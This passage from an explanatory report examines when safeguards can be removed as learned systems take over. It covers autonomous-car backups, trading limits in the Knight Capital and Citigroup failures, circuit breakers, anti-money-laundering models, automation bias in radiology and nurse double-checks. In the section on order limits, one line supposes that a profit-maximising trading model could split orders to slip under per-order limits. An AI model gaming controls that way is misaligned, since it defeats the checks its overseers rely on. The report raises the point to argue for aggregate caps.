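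Waymo's report predates its newest cars, which the company said in 2024 would have 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars. The report's short description leaves unclear how separate the collision-avoidance systems are from the main software. If both use the same lidar, dirt or bad alignment could cause errors in both.

Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, describes a similar arrangement in its own publications. A collision-avoidance system runs alongside the main driving software, uses different methods to look for anything in the vehicle's immediate path, and can apply the brakes. As with the lidar monitor in the simulated driving study, Zoox would need to remeasure the system's coverage whenever it retrains the main software.

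Both companies chose to keep a separate check on their learned driving software, even though they have strong commercial reasons to avoid unnecessary stops. This suggests that experienced developers consider the check worthwhile, but their descriptions don't measure how many crashes it prevents. A fleet's crash rate doesn't show this either, because it reflects the combined performance of the main software and its backups. The companies could provide better evidence by publishing how often the backup braked, how often it was right to brake, and what the main software was about to do each time.

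American regulators are also considering which manual controls automated cars still need. On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with the Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel or brake pedal. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry the same day. According to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency will examine the technical data behind Tesla's claim that the car meets all applicable standards, including whether Tesla decided that some of them didn't apply. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the agency has separately proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars.

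Removing the brake pedal from a car that always drives itself may make little difference to safety during an ordinary trip, when nobody can reach the pedal anyway. The removal matters more when a technician has to move a broken car or an employee supervises a test. A stop button for passengers only partly replaces the pedal if it sends a request to the driving software, since the software may be what has failed. To replace the pedal fully, the button would need its own connection to the brakes, and the car would need a way to stop without creating a new danger in traffic.

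## Finance: which limits stop a faulty trading or payment system?

Some trading firms have had limits that were written down or displayed on a screen but couldn't block an order. Such limits were one reason the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012. The same kinds of limits now apply to learned trading models, although neither Knight's loss nor the far larger order that Citigroup entered by mistake in 2022 involved machine learning.

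### The layers between a model and the market

A trading model often produces only a *signal*, such as a prediction that a share will rise. Other software turns the signal into orders. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), guidance from the EU's markets regulator, counts machine learning as part of algorithmic trading even if the model only influences the orders. ESMA notes that some firms already use neural networks, reinforcement learning or generative AI to produce signals, which conventional software then trades on, often without human intervention.

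Several layers can stop a bad signal from becoming a large loss:

| Layer | What it does | Who controls it | What it may share with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order-size and price limits | Reject an order that is too large or too far from the market price | The trading firm or its broker | Servers, code and price data |
| Exposure cap | Blocks new orders once the firm's total position is too large | The firm's risk managers | The record of completed trades |
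| Kill switch | Cancels open orders and stops new ones | The firm, and often the exchange as well | The order system, if the firm's switch runs on it |
| Exchange pause | Stops trading for everyone when prices move too fast | The exchange | Usually only market prices |
| Settlement delay | Leaves time between a trade and the exchange of shares for money | Clearing houses and regulators | Nothing, but someone has to notice the error |

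A price limit compares an order's price with a recent market price. If the limit and the model both take that market price from a feed that has frozen, the limit can fail to block a mispriced order from the model. Exchange pauses avoid this problem because the exchange has its own prices and computers, but a pause starts only after the market has moved.

American shares settle one business day after a trade, which gives exchanges some time to cancel obvious mistakes. They rarely do, because other people have already traded at the new prices. After Knight's error, they cancelled trades in only six stocks.

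A delay is more useful for payments, because a bank that notices a fraud in time can stop the transfer. Slow transfers were therefore a hidden safeguard. Euro transfers can now arrive within ten seconds, and since October 2025 EU law has required banks in the euro area to check that the recipient's name matches the account before sending a transfer. In October 2024, Britain restored some of the delay by allowing banks to hold a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

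### Knight Capital and the missing counter

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. For each customer order, called the parent, its order router sent smaller child orders to the exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. The account of what went wrong comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)'s settlement order against the firm.

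The router contained an old function called Power Peg. A counter in Power Peg added up the shares traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter earlier in the program so that another application could use it, and didn't retest Power Peg. The counter was ordinary bookkeeping, but it had also kept Power Peg from trading without end.

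In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that reused a flag once used to activate Power Peg. A technician copied the code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work. When the market opened on 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg. The router made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes.

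Another part of Knight's system had registered that the parent orders were complete, but that information never reached the router. The router also had no check comparing the orders it sent with those it had received. Knight's price limit didn't apply to these orders because they had arrived before the market opened.

The unwanted shares went into an internal account with a $2 million limit, but that limit wasn't connected to order entry. Knight ended up with positions worth about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. Senior staff could see the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't show the limits, raised no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy.

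An exposure cap that blocked orders would have stopped the trading without anyone needing to understand the fault. At that morning's average rate, Knight would have reached even a generous $100 million cap in about 40 seconds. Instead, the staff had to find the cause while the router kept trading. They guessed wrong and removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

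Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but the emails were not designed as alerts and staff did not act on them. Knight had received an earlier warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk used test data in the live market. It fixed that system without checking whether others could also send bad orders. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under its market access rule, which had been adopted three years earlier (SEC, 2013).

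### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the value, which created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), later fined the bank a total of £61.6 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) traces where the orders stopped:

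| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks at order entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected for missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still active when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The hard blocks removed more than half of the value, but the remaining orders were still worth about 3,400 times the intended sale. The blocks applied to each order separately, at $2 billion or 200 million shares, so hundreds of orders just under the limit could pass together.

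The other warnings were soft alerts. A single window listed 711 messages, of which 18 were visible without scrolling, and the trader overrode every soft warning among them with one click. The list included a warning about the total value, but it gave no figure because market data was missing that morning. Because of the missing data, the field the trader checked multiplied 58 million units by a default price of minus one, and so showed almost exactly the number the trader expected. The trader then clicked "OK" on a last window that showed the correct remaining total of about $196 billion.

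Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares in 14 minutes. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside Britain fell to just over 4 percent below its previous close. The sales probably caused the fall, because Citigroup was selling in 13 countries at once on a British bank holiday, though the FCA says only that the two coincided. The bank lost $48 million. Neither of the teams responsible for monitoring trades raised the alarm in time, and the trader found the mistake on a separate risk screen.

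The damage could have been far greater if the trading program had been faster. It was designed to spread sales over the day to get a better average price, so it had sold less than 1 percent of the $189 billion it received when the trader cancelled. Like the small pump on the fuel tank, the slow pace gave someone time to notice. A learned program that finished orders sooner could look like an improvement but leave less time to notice an error.

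Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013. The FCA found that the same block in London would have cancelled every order. Within two weeks of the error, the bank added a $4 billion block in London and cut the limit for single orders to $250 million. It also tightened a control that suspends trading in a share whose price has moved too far. The bank had relaxed that control from 5 to 15 percent during the market volatility of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since.

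### A duplicate check that wasn't

A previous accident at Citigroup is closer to the decision an organisation faces when it replaces an old controller. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how, in January 2021, the business side asked engineers to switch off some risk checks in an order router because another system performed the same checks earlier. Because of a software bug, this also switched off the router's controls on duplicate orders, volume and price.

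Nobody noticed for four months that the control was off. In May 2021 Citigroup's router began to generate about 600 orders a second for a single share. Staff monitoring the program saw no alerts, because the alerts came from that control. An outside exchange spotted the unusual behaviour, and the router had generated 1,066,493 orders by the time Citigroup stopped it.

The reasoning behind the request was partly sound, because the parent-order checks were duplicates. The mistake was to assume that switching them off would affect nothing else. Testing the router with a stream of repeated orders after the change would have shown the problem.

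### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell more than 5 percent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, according to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Much of the selling came from an investment fund's program for selling E-Minis, futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the program sold contracts equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. When fast traders began passing contracts back and forth among themselves, volume rose and the program sold faster.

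Many investors leave *stop-loss orders*, which sell automatically once the price drops to a set level. Each sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next order. Under a fixed rule, the Chicago exchange CME stopped matching trades for five seconds if a chain of these orders threatened to move the price too far. Traders could still submit orders during the pause. FIA's *Special report CFTC and SEC hold first meeting joint advisory committee* describes the pause as a way to let buyers arrive before the waiting orders execute.

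The pause began at 2:45:28. Selling pressure then eased, buyers returned and the price recovered, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The fund's program kept selling into the rising market until 2:51. The pause helped by giving other traders a moment to respond, but it did not correct the program.

CME Group (2010) credits the pause with the recovery of the whole stock market that day. The timing supports this claim, but it rests on one event with no comparison, and CME has an interest in the conclusion. The market also remained fragile. FIA reports that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but the number of orders waiting near the market price stayed much lower than before.

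The pause covered futures but not individual shares, some of which traded for as little as a penny in the following minutes. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. An official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but that five seconds might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

### Do halts make traders rush?

In June 2010 the SEC approved a trading halt for individual shares. If a share's price moved 10 percent within five minutes, all American exchanges had to stop trading it for five minutes, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) explains. From 2013 moving price bands replaced this rule. Exchanges now reject trades outside the band and halt trading in the share if its price stays at the edge for 15 seconds.

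Economists have long objected that a halt can bring about the fall it is meant to stop, which is called the *magnet effect*. Suppose trading stops when the market is down 5 percent, and it's down 4.8. An investor who has to sell today may sell immediately for fear that trading will stop first, and if many do so, the market reaches the threshold. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which a threshold makes prices more volatile as they approach it and more likely to hit it.

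In January 2016, for example, China introduced a rule that halted the stock market for 15 minutes after a fall of 5 percent and closed it for the day after a fall of 7 percent. On 7 January the market hit the first threshold within 15 minutes of opening, and it hit the second within minutes of reopening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, four days after it took effect. The market might have fallen sharply anyway, but with only two percentage points between the thresholds, investors had good reason to sell quickly when trading resumed.

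In the United States, trading across the whole stock market halts when prices fall by 7, 13 or 20 percent. This happened four times in March 2020, and an industry working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. The group included the exchanges that run the halts, so its conclusion isn't disinterested.

*How effective are trading pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) examines halts in individual shares using order data from the Nasdaq exchange. It found that traders behaved differently when they expected a halt. The halts interrupted price trends and helped the market find a new price, but volatility and trading costs were higher afterwards. This weakens the case for using halts to calm investors. It matters less when halts are used against a faulty program, because the aim is then to break the trend long enough for someone to intervene.

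A firm's own order limits don't have a magnet effect on the market, because other traders don't know what the limits are. But the firm's own model, if trained to maximise profit, could learn that smaller orders get through. It could then split its trades to stay under a limit on each order, which only a cap on the total would prevent.

### When a model replaces money-laundering rules

Banks must look for customers who may be laundering money. They traditionally use fixed rules, such as one that raises an alert when an account receives many cash deposits just below a reporting threshold. Investigators then review the alerts, most of which are false.

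HSBC worked with Google on a model that scores each customer's risk instead of applying fixed rules. In 2023 the companies reported that it found two to four times as much confirmed suspicious activity as the old rules and cut the number of alerts by more than 60 percent. The old rules were a low standard to beat. In 2021 the FCA fined HSBC £63.9 million for weaknesses in them, including thresholds that made it almost impossible for some rules to raise an alert.

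The reported gains are large, but the figures come from the bank and its supplier, and a higher total doesn't mean that the model finds everything the rules found. Suppose the rules lead to 50 confirmed cases a year and the model leads to 150, but only 40 of the original 50 are among them. The bank would miss ten cases it used to catch, even though the total had tripled. Those ten might all be of one rare type that a particular rule was written for.

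A model can also inherit the gaps in the old rules, because investigators have mostly examined the customers those rules flagged. Jullum, Løland and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting money laundering transactions with machine learning*, found that a model tested on data from the Norwegian bank DNB performed less well when they left out alerts that investigators had reviewed and dismissed. To find out what the model misses, a bank can run the old rules in shadow mode alongside it and investigate a sample of the alerts that only the rules raise. American regulators encouraged such trials in 2018 by saying that they wouldn't automatically treat a bank's existing system as deficient if an AI trial found cases that system had missed.

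Some fixed rules have to stay whatever the model predicts. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and banks must block payments to people and companies under sanctions. These checks rely on a number or a list rather than judgement, so a model can add little to them, although it can help match misspelt names.

### What the trading rules require

The American market access rule, in force since 2011, requires brokers to have controls that prevent orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an erroneous price or size, or duplicate earlier orders. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of them, review them regularly and have its chief executive certify them each year. The rule doesn't mention machine learning, but it applies to an order whether a person, a fixed program or a neural network produced it.

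EU law is more specific. Firms that trade by algorithm must have:

- price collars, which block orders too far from the market price
- a maximum value for each order
- a maximum volume for each order
- a maximum number of messages to the exchange
- a limit on how often a strategy can repeat itself without a person's approval

Firms also need a kill switch. ESMA's briefing isn't binding, but it sets out how supervisors should read these requirements. Hard blocks are mandatory, while soft alerts are recommended. Firms should apply limits to both parent and child orders, and check the running total of child orders in case the program gets stuck in a loop. A working check on that total would have caught Knight's fault.

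ESMA is less strict about independence. It recommends writing hard limits into the trading algorithm where possible. This makes them difficult for a trader to evade, but like any limit inside a controller, they can fail or disappear along with it. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) praises a safer arrangement, in which an internal server checks every order and blocks any that breach a limit before they leave the firm. When a broker lets clients trade through its systems, however, ESMA requires the broker to apply its own controls, whatever controls the clients have.

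Supervisors have found the controls to be common but uneven. ESMA's review, a response to the May 2022 crash in Nordic markets, found that most firms had pre-trade controls but that their practices were "often divergent and not always robust". The FCA assessed ten firms that trade with their own money, using the EU standard that Britain kept after Brexit. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, but at some it was unclear who was responsible for them, and some compliance staff did not understand well how the controls worked. The FCA asked two firms for *attestations*, formal assurances of progress, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

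Neither review measured whether firms that use machine learning control their orders better or worse than others. ESMA advises firms to set limits that account for the full range of possible signals, including those from models that can respond differently to the same input. It also advises them to consider retesting a model after retraining it, and to watch for small adjustments that add up to a large untested change. AI trading systems are not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses.

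A firm's own limits can't protect the market when many firms make the same mistake. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that widespread use of similar models could lead firms to take the same positions and sell together under stress. Every order might be within its firm's limits, so the exchange pause would be the first safeguard to respond.

### How far financial limits resemble physical ones

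A cap on total exposure stops a trading system at a fixed limit, much as a float switch stops the flow into a full tank. The cap is easier to test because a firm can send an absurdly large order through a copy of its system every night, while a similar test of the float switch would mean overfilling the tank.

Software limits are much easier to change unnoticed than physical safeguards such as relief valves. The PRA found that Citigroup's equity derivatives traders changed a maximum-size limit about 985 times in just over a year without the approval required by the bank's own policy, and 31 of the changes raised the limit. Financial limits therefore need protections, such as separate permissions and a record of every change, against the people and programs they restrict.

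Stopping can also be less safe in a market than in a plant. In May 2018, Citigroup had to buy and sell 3.5 million shares of one company simultaneously to move a client's holding from another bank. The exchange correctly rejected both orders because each exceeded its size limit. Staff saw only the rejected purchase, so they split it and resubmitted part of it. Without the matching sale, the purchase drove up the closing price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. A kill switch can cause the same problem on a larger scale if it cancels trades that were offsetting a risk, so the firm also needs a way to reduce any positions that remain after orders stop.

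## Can a human check replace an automatic one?

When an upgrade removes an interlock, the organisation often tells somebody to watch the new system instead, so the number of safeguards stays the same on paper. Most of the experiments on how well people do this job come from medicine, where researchers can plant errors and count how many of them people catch.

### What makes a human check independent

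Suppose the owner of the fuel tank removes the float switch and tells an operator to watch the learned controller's display. The operator first needs a separate source of information. If the display shows the model's own estimate of the level, it will look normal when the estimate is wrong, so the operator has to check the tank itself or a second gauge. The signallers on the Cambrian line had no separate source.

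The operator also needs enough time. The bigger pump would fill the remaining space in two hours, so an operator who visits every four hours would arrive too late in about half of cases.

The operator must also be able to cut the pump's power without asking permission or fearing blame for a false alarm. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research, notes that junior nurses in hospitals may hesitate to question a dose that a senior colleague has prepared.

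Finally, the operator has to stay in practice. Someone who last ran the tank by hand three years ago may recognise a problem and still respond badly.

These conditions make a human check possible, but they don't guarantee that the person will pay attention. The Uber operator in Tempe could see the road and reach the brake, but she was looking down. Citigroup's trader dismissed a long list of warnings with one click.

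### Radiologists who received wrong advice

Radiologists who read mammograms with AI help can also see the images, so they seem to have information separate from the AI's opinion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether that is enough to catch the AI's mistakes. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

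| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestions were good. When they were bad, the most experienced radiologists graded more than twice as many images correctly as the least experienced, but still got over half wrong. Diagnostic Imaging reported that the radiologists never graded the images without suggestions, so it is unknown how many of the 12 they would have graded correctly on their own.

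In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme read 60 mammograms unaided, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI program that marks suspicious areas. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. The set included 14 cancers that the program had missed. The median reader missed 29 percent of these when unaided and 61 percent when using the program.

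Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer fixations on the missed cancers when readers had the program (0.44 per second instead of 0.47), according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. That difference is small compared with the fall in detection, so readers may also have looked at some cancers and dismissed them because the program hadn't marked them.

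The readers did not always follow the program. On healthy women whom it had wrongly marked, they gave the right answer 39 percent of the time, up from 21 percent unaided. A false mark may be easier to catch than a missing one because it gives the reader a specific spot to inspect. Or the readers may have become more reluctant to recall anyone by the second round, which would lower both detection and false alarms. Every reader used the program in the second round, so the order may account for some of the change.

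In a Milan study, *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI assisted mammography interpretation*, six radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly changed 30 percent of a real program's recommendations by one grade, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. When the program gave no explanation, radiologists followed 36 percent of the wrong recommendations, and the least experienced did so most often. The figure fell to about 17 percent when the program also showed a heat map of the areas that had influenced it. But the heat maps came in the last of three rounds, so practice may have helped. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, warns that such a map can also make a wrong assessment more convincing.

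In one small study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, very experienced readers did no worse when the AI raised false alarms. Nine readers looked at 20 scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI reported an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and in 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Thirty readings are too few to rule out a small effect. The result also concerns only false alarms, which the British readers resisted too, so it isn't evidence that experts will notice what an AI has missed.

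### Does training people to doubt the machine help?

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested doctors who had been taught about AI and could choose whether to consult a language model. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that wrong advice still misled them. The control group scored 84.9 percent, and doctors who received wrong advice scored 14 percentage points lower, according to a newsletter by Patel. The control group had received correct advice, so part of the gap may come from lacking correct advice rather than from following wrong advice, but the trial shows that training did not fully protect the doctors from being misled.

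A human checker may also reach the right answer and still act on the wrong one. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists received wrong estimates of patients' cancer risk. In 19.4 percent of the cases they had graded correctly, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to fit the estimate. A hospital testing a human check should therefore look at what people do as well as what they conclude.

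These percentages are not good estimates of how often a human check fails in daily work. The advice was wrong in 30 percent of the main test cases in Cologne and Milan and 47 percent in Britain. A program in routine use is wrong much less often, which gives its users less reason to doubt it. But people may take more care when a real patient could be harmed.

### A better team with a weaker checker

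AI support can weaken the human check and still improve the overall result. Sánchez describes a Swedish breast screening trial of 105,934 participants in which AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 and cut the reading workload by 44 percent. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI support than with standard reading. In a smaller laboratory study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, readers were also more accurate on average with AI.

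An invented example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose that out of 100 cancers, a radiologist alone finds 75, an AI program finds 85, and the radiologist accepts everything the program finds. If the radiologist caught 71 percent of the 15 the program missed, as the British readers did unaided, the pair would miss about four cancers. At 39 percent, they would miss about nine. That is still far fewer than the 25 the radiologist would miss alone, so the clinic should use the program. But anyone who assessed the risk as if the radiologist were an independent safeguard would underestimate the missed cancers by about half.

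### Polish colonoscopists after AI became routine

A person who relies on AI may also lose skill, which matters when the AI is switched off or fails. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced a program that highlights polyps, which they then used only on some days. Looking only at examinations done without AI, the researchers compared how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in the three months before the program arrived and the three months after.

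The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 percent) before AI and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) afterwards. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference.

The study's weakness is that other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The patients may have been different, and busier doctors may have spent less time looking, but the researchers had no record of inspection times. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by chance.

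In the second period, doctors using the AI program found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, which is also below the original 28.4 percent. Either a change in the patients or a loss of skill that the program only partly made up for would explain why the rates were low both with and without AI, and the data can't distinguish the two.

### The Norwegian and Japanese results

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no loss of skill among thirteen doctors in Norway. They performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, before AI was introduced, while they used it, and after it was removed. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

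| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant, so the experienced doctors may never have relied on the program enough to lose skill.

The two studies also differed in how the doctors were using AI when they were measured. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. That would reassure a hospital that drops a program permanently, but it helps less at a plant where an operator has to take over within minutes of a failure, because the skill has no time to return.

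A Japanese hospital is a closer comparison with the Polish one because AI was available in half of its examination rooms. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed it for three years and matched 4,712 patients. Detection without AI did not decline, but doctors could have improved for other reasons in that time, which could hide a loss.

A letter about these data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that colonoscopies in the rooms without AI found more of the larger adenomas and detected invasive cancers at more than twice the rate. The letter suggests that the program draws attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. If so, a rising detection rate could hide a weaker check. This reinterprets one hospital's results, but the hypothesis is worth testing.

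Loss of skill is plausible but unproven in colonoscopy. Organisations can still guard against it with little effort by having staff do some of their work unaided and recording how well they do it.

### Two nurses and one dose

Human checks can lose their independence even when no AI is involved. Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a medicine before a patient gets it. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital.

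The rules required a double check for 3,563 of the doses, but only 36 of these, or 1 percent, got an independent one. For 92.5 percent, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, for example by stating the dose and asking for agreement. The remaining 6.5 percent had an incomplete check or none. Compliance appeared excellent, but errors were not significantly less common among the double-checked doses. Each double check took an average of 6.4 minutes.

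This result is evidence against double checks as the hospital practised them, but only 36 of those checks were independent, too few to judge whether independent checks work.

The other 1,577 doses did not require a second check, but nurses chose to do one for 416 of them. The odds of an error were 29 percent lower for those 416 doses. A nurse who asks for an optional check may have noticed something odd and want a real answer. Alternatively, careful nurses may ask for checks more often and make fewer errors anyway. An observational study can't separate these explanations.

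An older trial, described in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines when two nurses checked them and 2.98 when one did, a reduction of 29 percent. If the second nurse had independently caught nine errors in ten, the rate would have fallen to about 0.3. A systematic review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found only 13 studies. Zhao and colleagues report that just one of the review's three good studies linked double checks to fewer errors.

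Zhao and colleagues trace skipped checks to interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medicine rooms and having no second nurse available. Two checkers may also each rely on the other. The review recommends reserving mandatory checks for higher-risk situations and providing the staff to do them properly.

*Medical error in neonatal units*, an Italian survey of 89 units, complicates that advice. Units that double-checked only high-risk drugs during preparation were more likely to report frequent errors than units that double-checked every drug. But units with no double check did not report significantly more errors than units that checked every drug, so the difference in checking probably doesn't explain the result. The units with targeted checks may have introduced them because they had many errors, or they may report more of their errors.

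### When people catch what the machine missed

People do catch automation's errors, and even with the AI beside them the British readers found more than a third of the cancers it had missed. Larger numbers come from a Swedish trial of 54,991 women, in which an AI program was one of three readers alongside two radiologists. A panel of radiologists discussed every woman whom any reader had flagged. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the results:

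| Who flagged the mammogram | Share recalled for tests | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| Both radiologists, but not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| The AI only | 4.6% | 22% |

The radiologists found some cancers that the AI had not flagged, so they added protection. But the panel also dismissed more than 95 percent of the women whom only the AI had flagged, even though the few it recalled were much more likely to have cancer. Only follow-up can show how many of the women it dismissed had cancer. A person who can overrule an alarm can therefore remove protection as well as add it.

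Outside medicine, the best examples involve people who had information that the failed system lacked. The driver near Barmouth reported that the screen showed the wrong speed, and the Citigroup trader looked at a separate risk screen. Neither check was reliable, but each could catch a fault that no designer had written a rule for.

### Which manual checks to keep and which to redesign

Checks that already use separate information should stay as they are, such as the operator walking past the tank or a second radiologist reading the image without seeing the AI's answer. Nurses should also stay free to ask for a check whenever something seems wrong. People can easily drop such checks during an upgrade, because a good display makes the walk seem like a waste of time.

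Other checks need redesigning because the person sees the answer before checking it:

- A radiologist can record a reading before opening the AI's output, as Pesapane advises. This is cheap, although none of these experiments tested it.
- A second nurse can work out the dose from the prescription without hearing the first nurse's figure.
- An operator who has to take over from a learned controller can run the plant by hand at regular intervals, with somebody measuring the results.

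The organisation should then plant known errors, with a safe way to stop them from taking effect, and count how many of them the reviewers catch, because a signature is not evidence that the reviewer checked the work.

Replacing the float switch with a person watching a screen would still be a bad exchange. An operator typically fails about ten times as often as the switch, so even a new, fully independent watcher would let through about ten times as many overflows. A watcher who already answers the buzzer would add no protection, because the risk calculation already includes that person's response.

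A human operator's failures are also harder to measure. As with a safety monitor, showing that an operator catches 99 percent of errors takes about 300 errors without a miss, or almost six years of testing at one planted error a week. As the controller improves, the operator sees fewer real errors and has less reason to keep looking. A float switch can seize from disuse too, but a technician can detect that with a yearly test.

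Unlike the float switch, the operator can notice things that nobody thought to measure, such as the smell of petrol, but only if they have time to walk around the tank. Even then, removing the switch would remove the protection it provides.

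## When is it safe to remove a safeguard?

Removing the float switch would make overflows far more frequent, but not every old safeguard is worth keeping. Some cost more than the damage they prevent, and a few cause harm themselves.

### What safeguards cost

Suppose the float switch trips by mistake once in ten years, stopping a delivery each time. On the earlier invented figures, the controller fails once in ten years and the operator deals with nine failures in ten, so the switch is needed about once in 100 years. Staff would see ten false trips for every genuine one. The small pump would prevent nine in ten of the spills anyway, so the switch prevents about one spill for every 100 false trips. The switch is still worth keeping if a spill does more harm than 100 interrupted deliveries, but staff who have seen only false trips may be tempted to bypass it.

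Someone also has to test and repair each safeguard. The Norwegian research institute SINTEF has a guideline for the oil and gas industry on keeping safety instrumented systems reliable throughout a plant's life. Each test creates a risk that someone will leave the safeguard disabled, as happened with a switch at Buncefield.

Safeguards can interfere with other systems too. Uber switched off Volvo's emergency braking partly because the car couldn't prioritise between two sets of braking commands. The prospect of a trading halt may also make investors rush to sell before it starts.

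Warnings use up attention. Clinicians ignore many of the drug warnings on their screens, according to *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016), a summary on the American patient safety site AHRQ PSNet. A warning that nobody reads adds no protection, and it makes people less likely to read the next one. Nobody can ignore a hard stop, but a mistaken one blocks something that should have gone ahead.

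### A drug alert that worked too well

Warfarin prevents blood clots, and patients who also take the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. At the University of Pennsylvania's hospital, pharmacists phoned clinicians who prescribed the two together, but some clinicians kept prescribing both. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial of a stronger safeguard.

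The trial began in August 2006 with nearly 2,000 doctors and nurse practitioners at two Philadelphia hospitals. Half continued to get phone calls. The other half got a window that blocked the order unless they called the pharmacy or stated that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. Clinicians used the pneumonia exception seven times.

Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes in 57 percent of the 194 cases where the window appeared, compared with 13.5 percent of the 148 cases in the group with phone calls.

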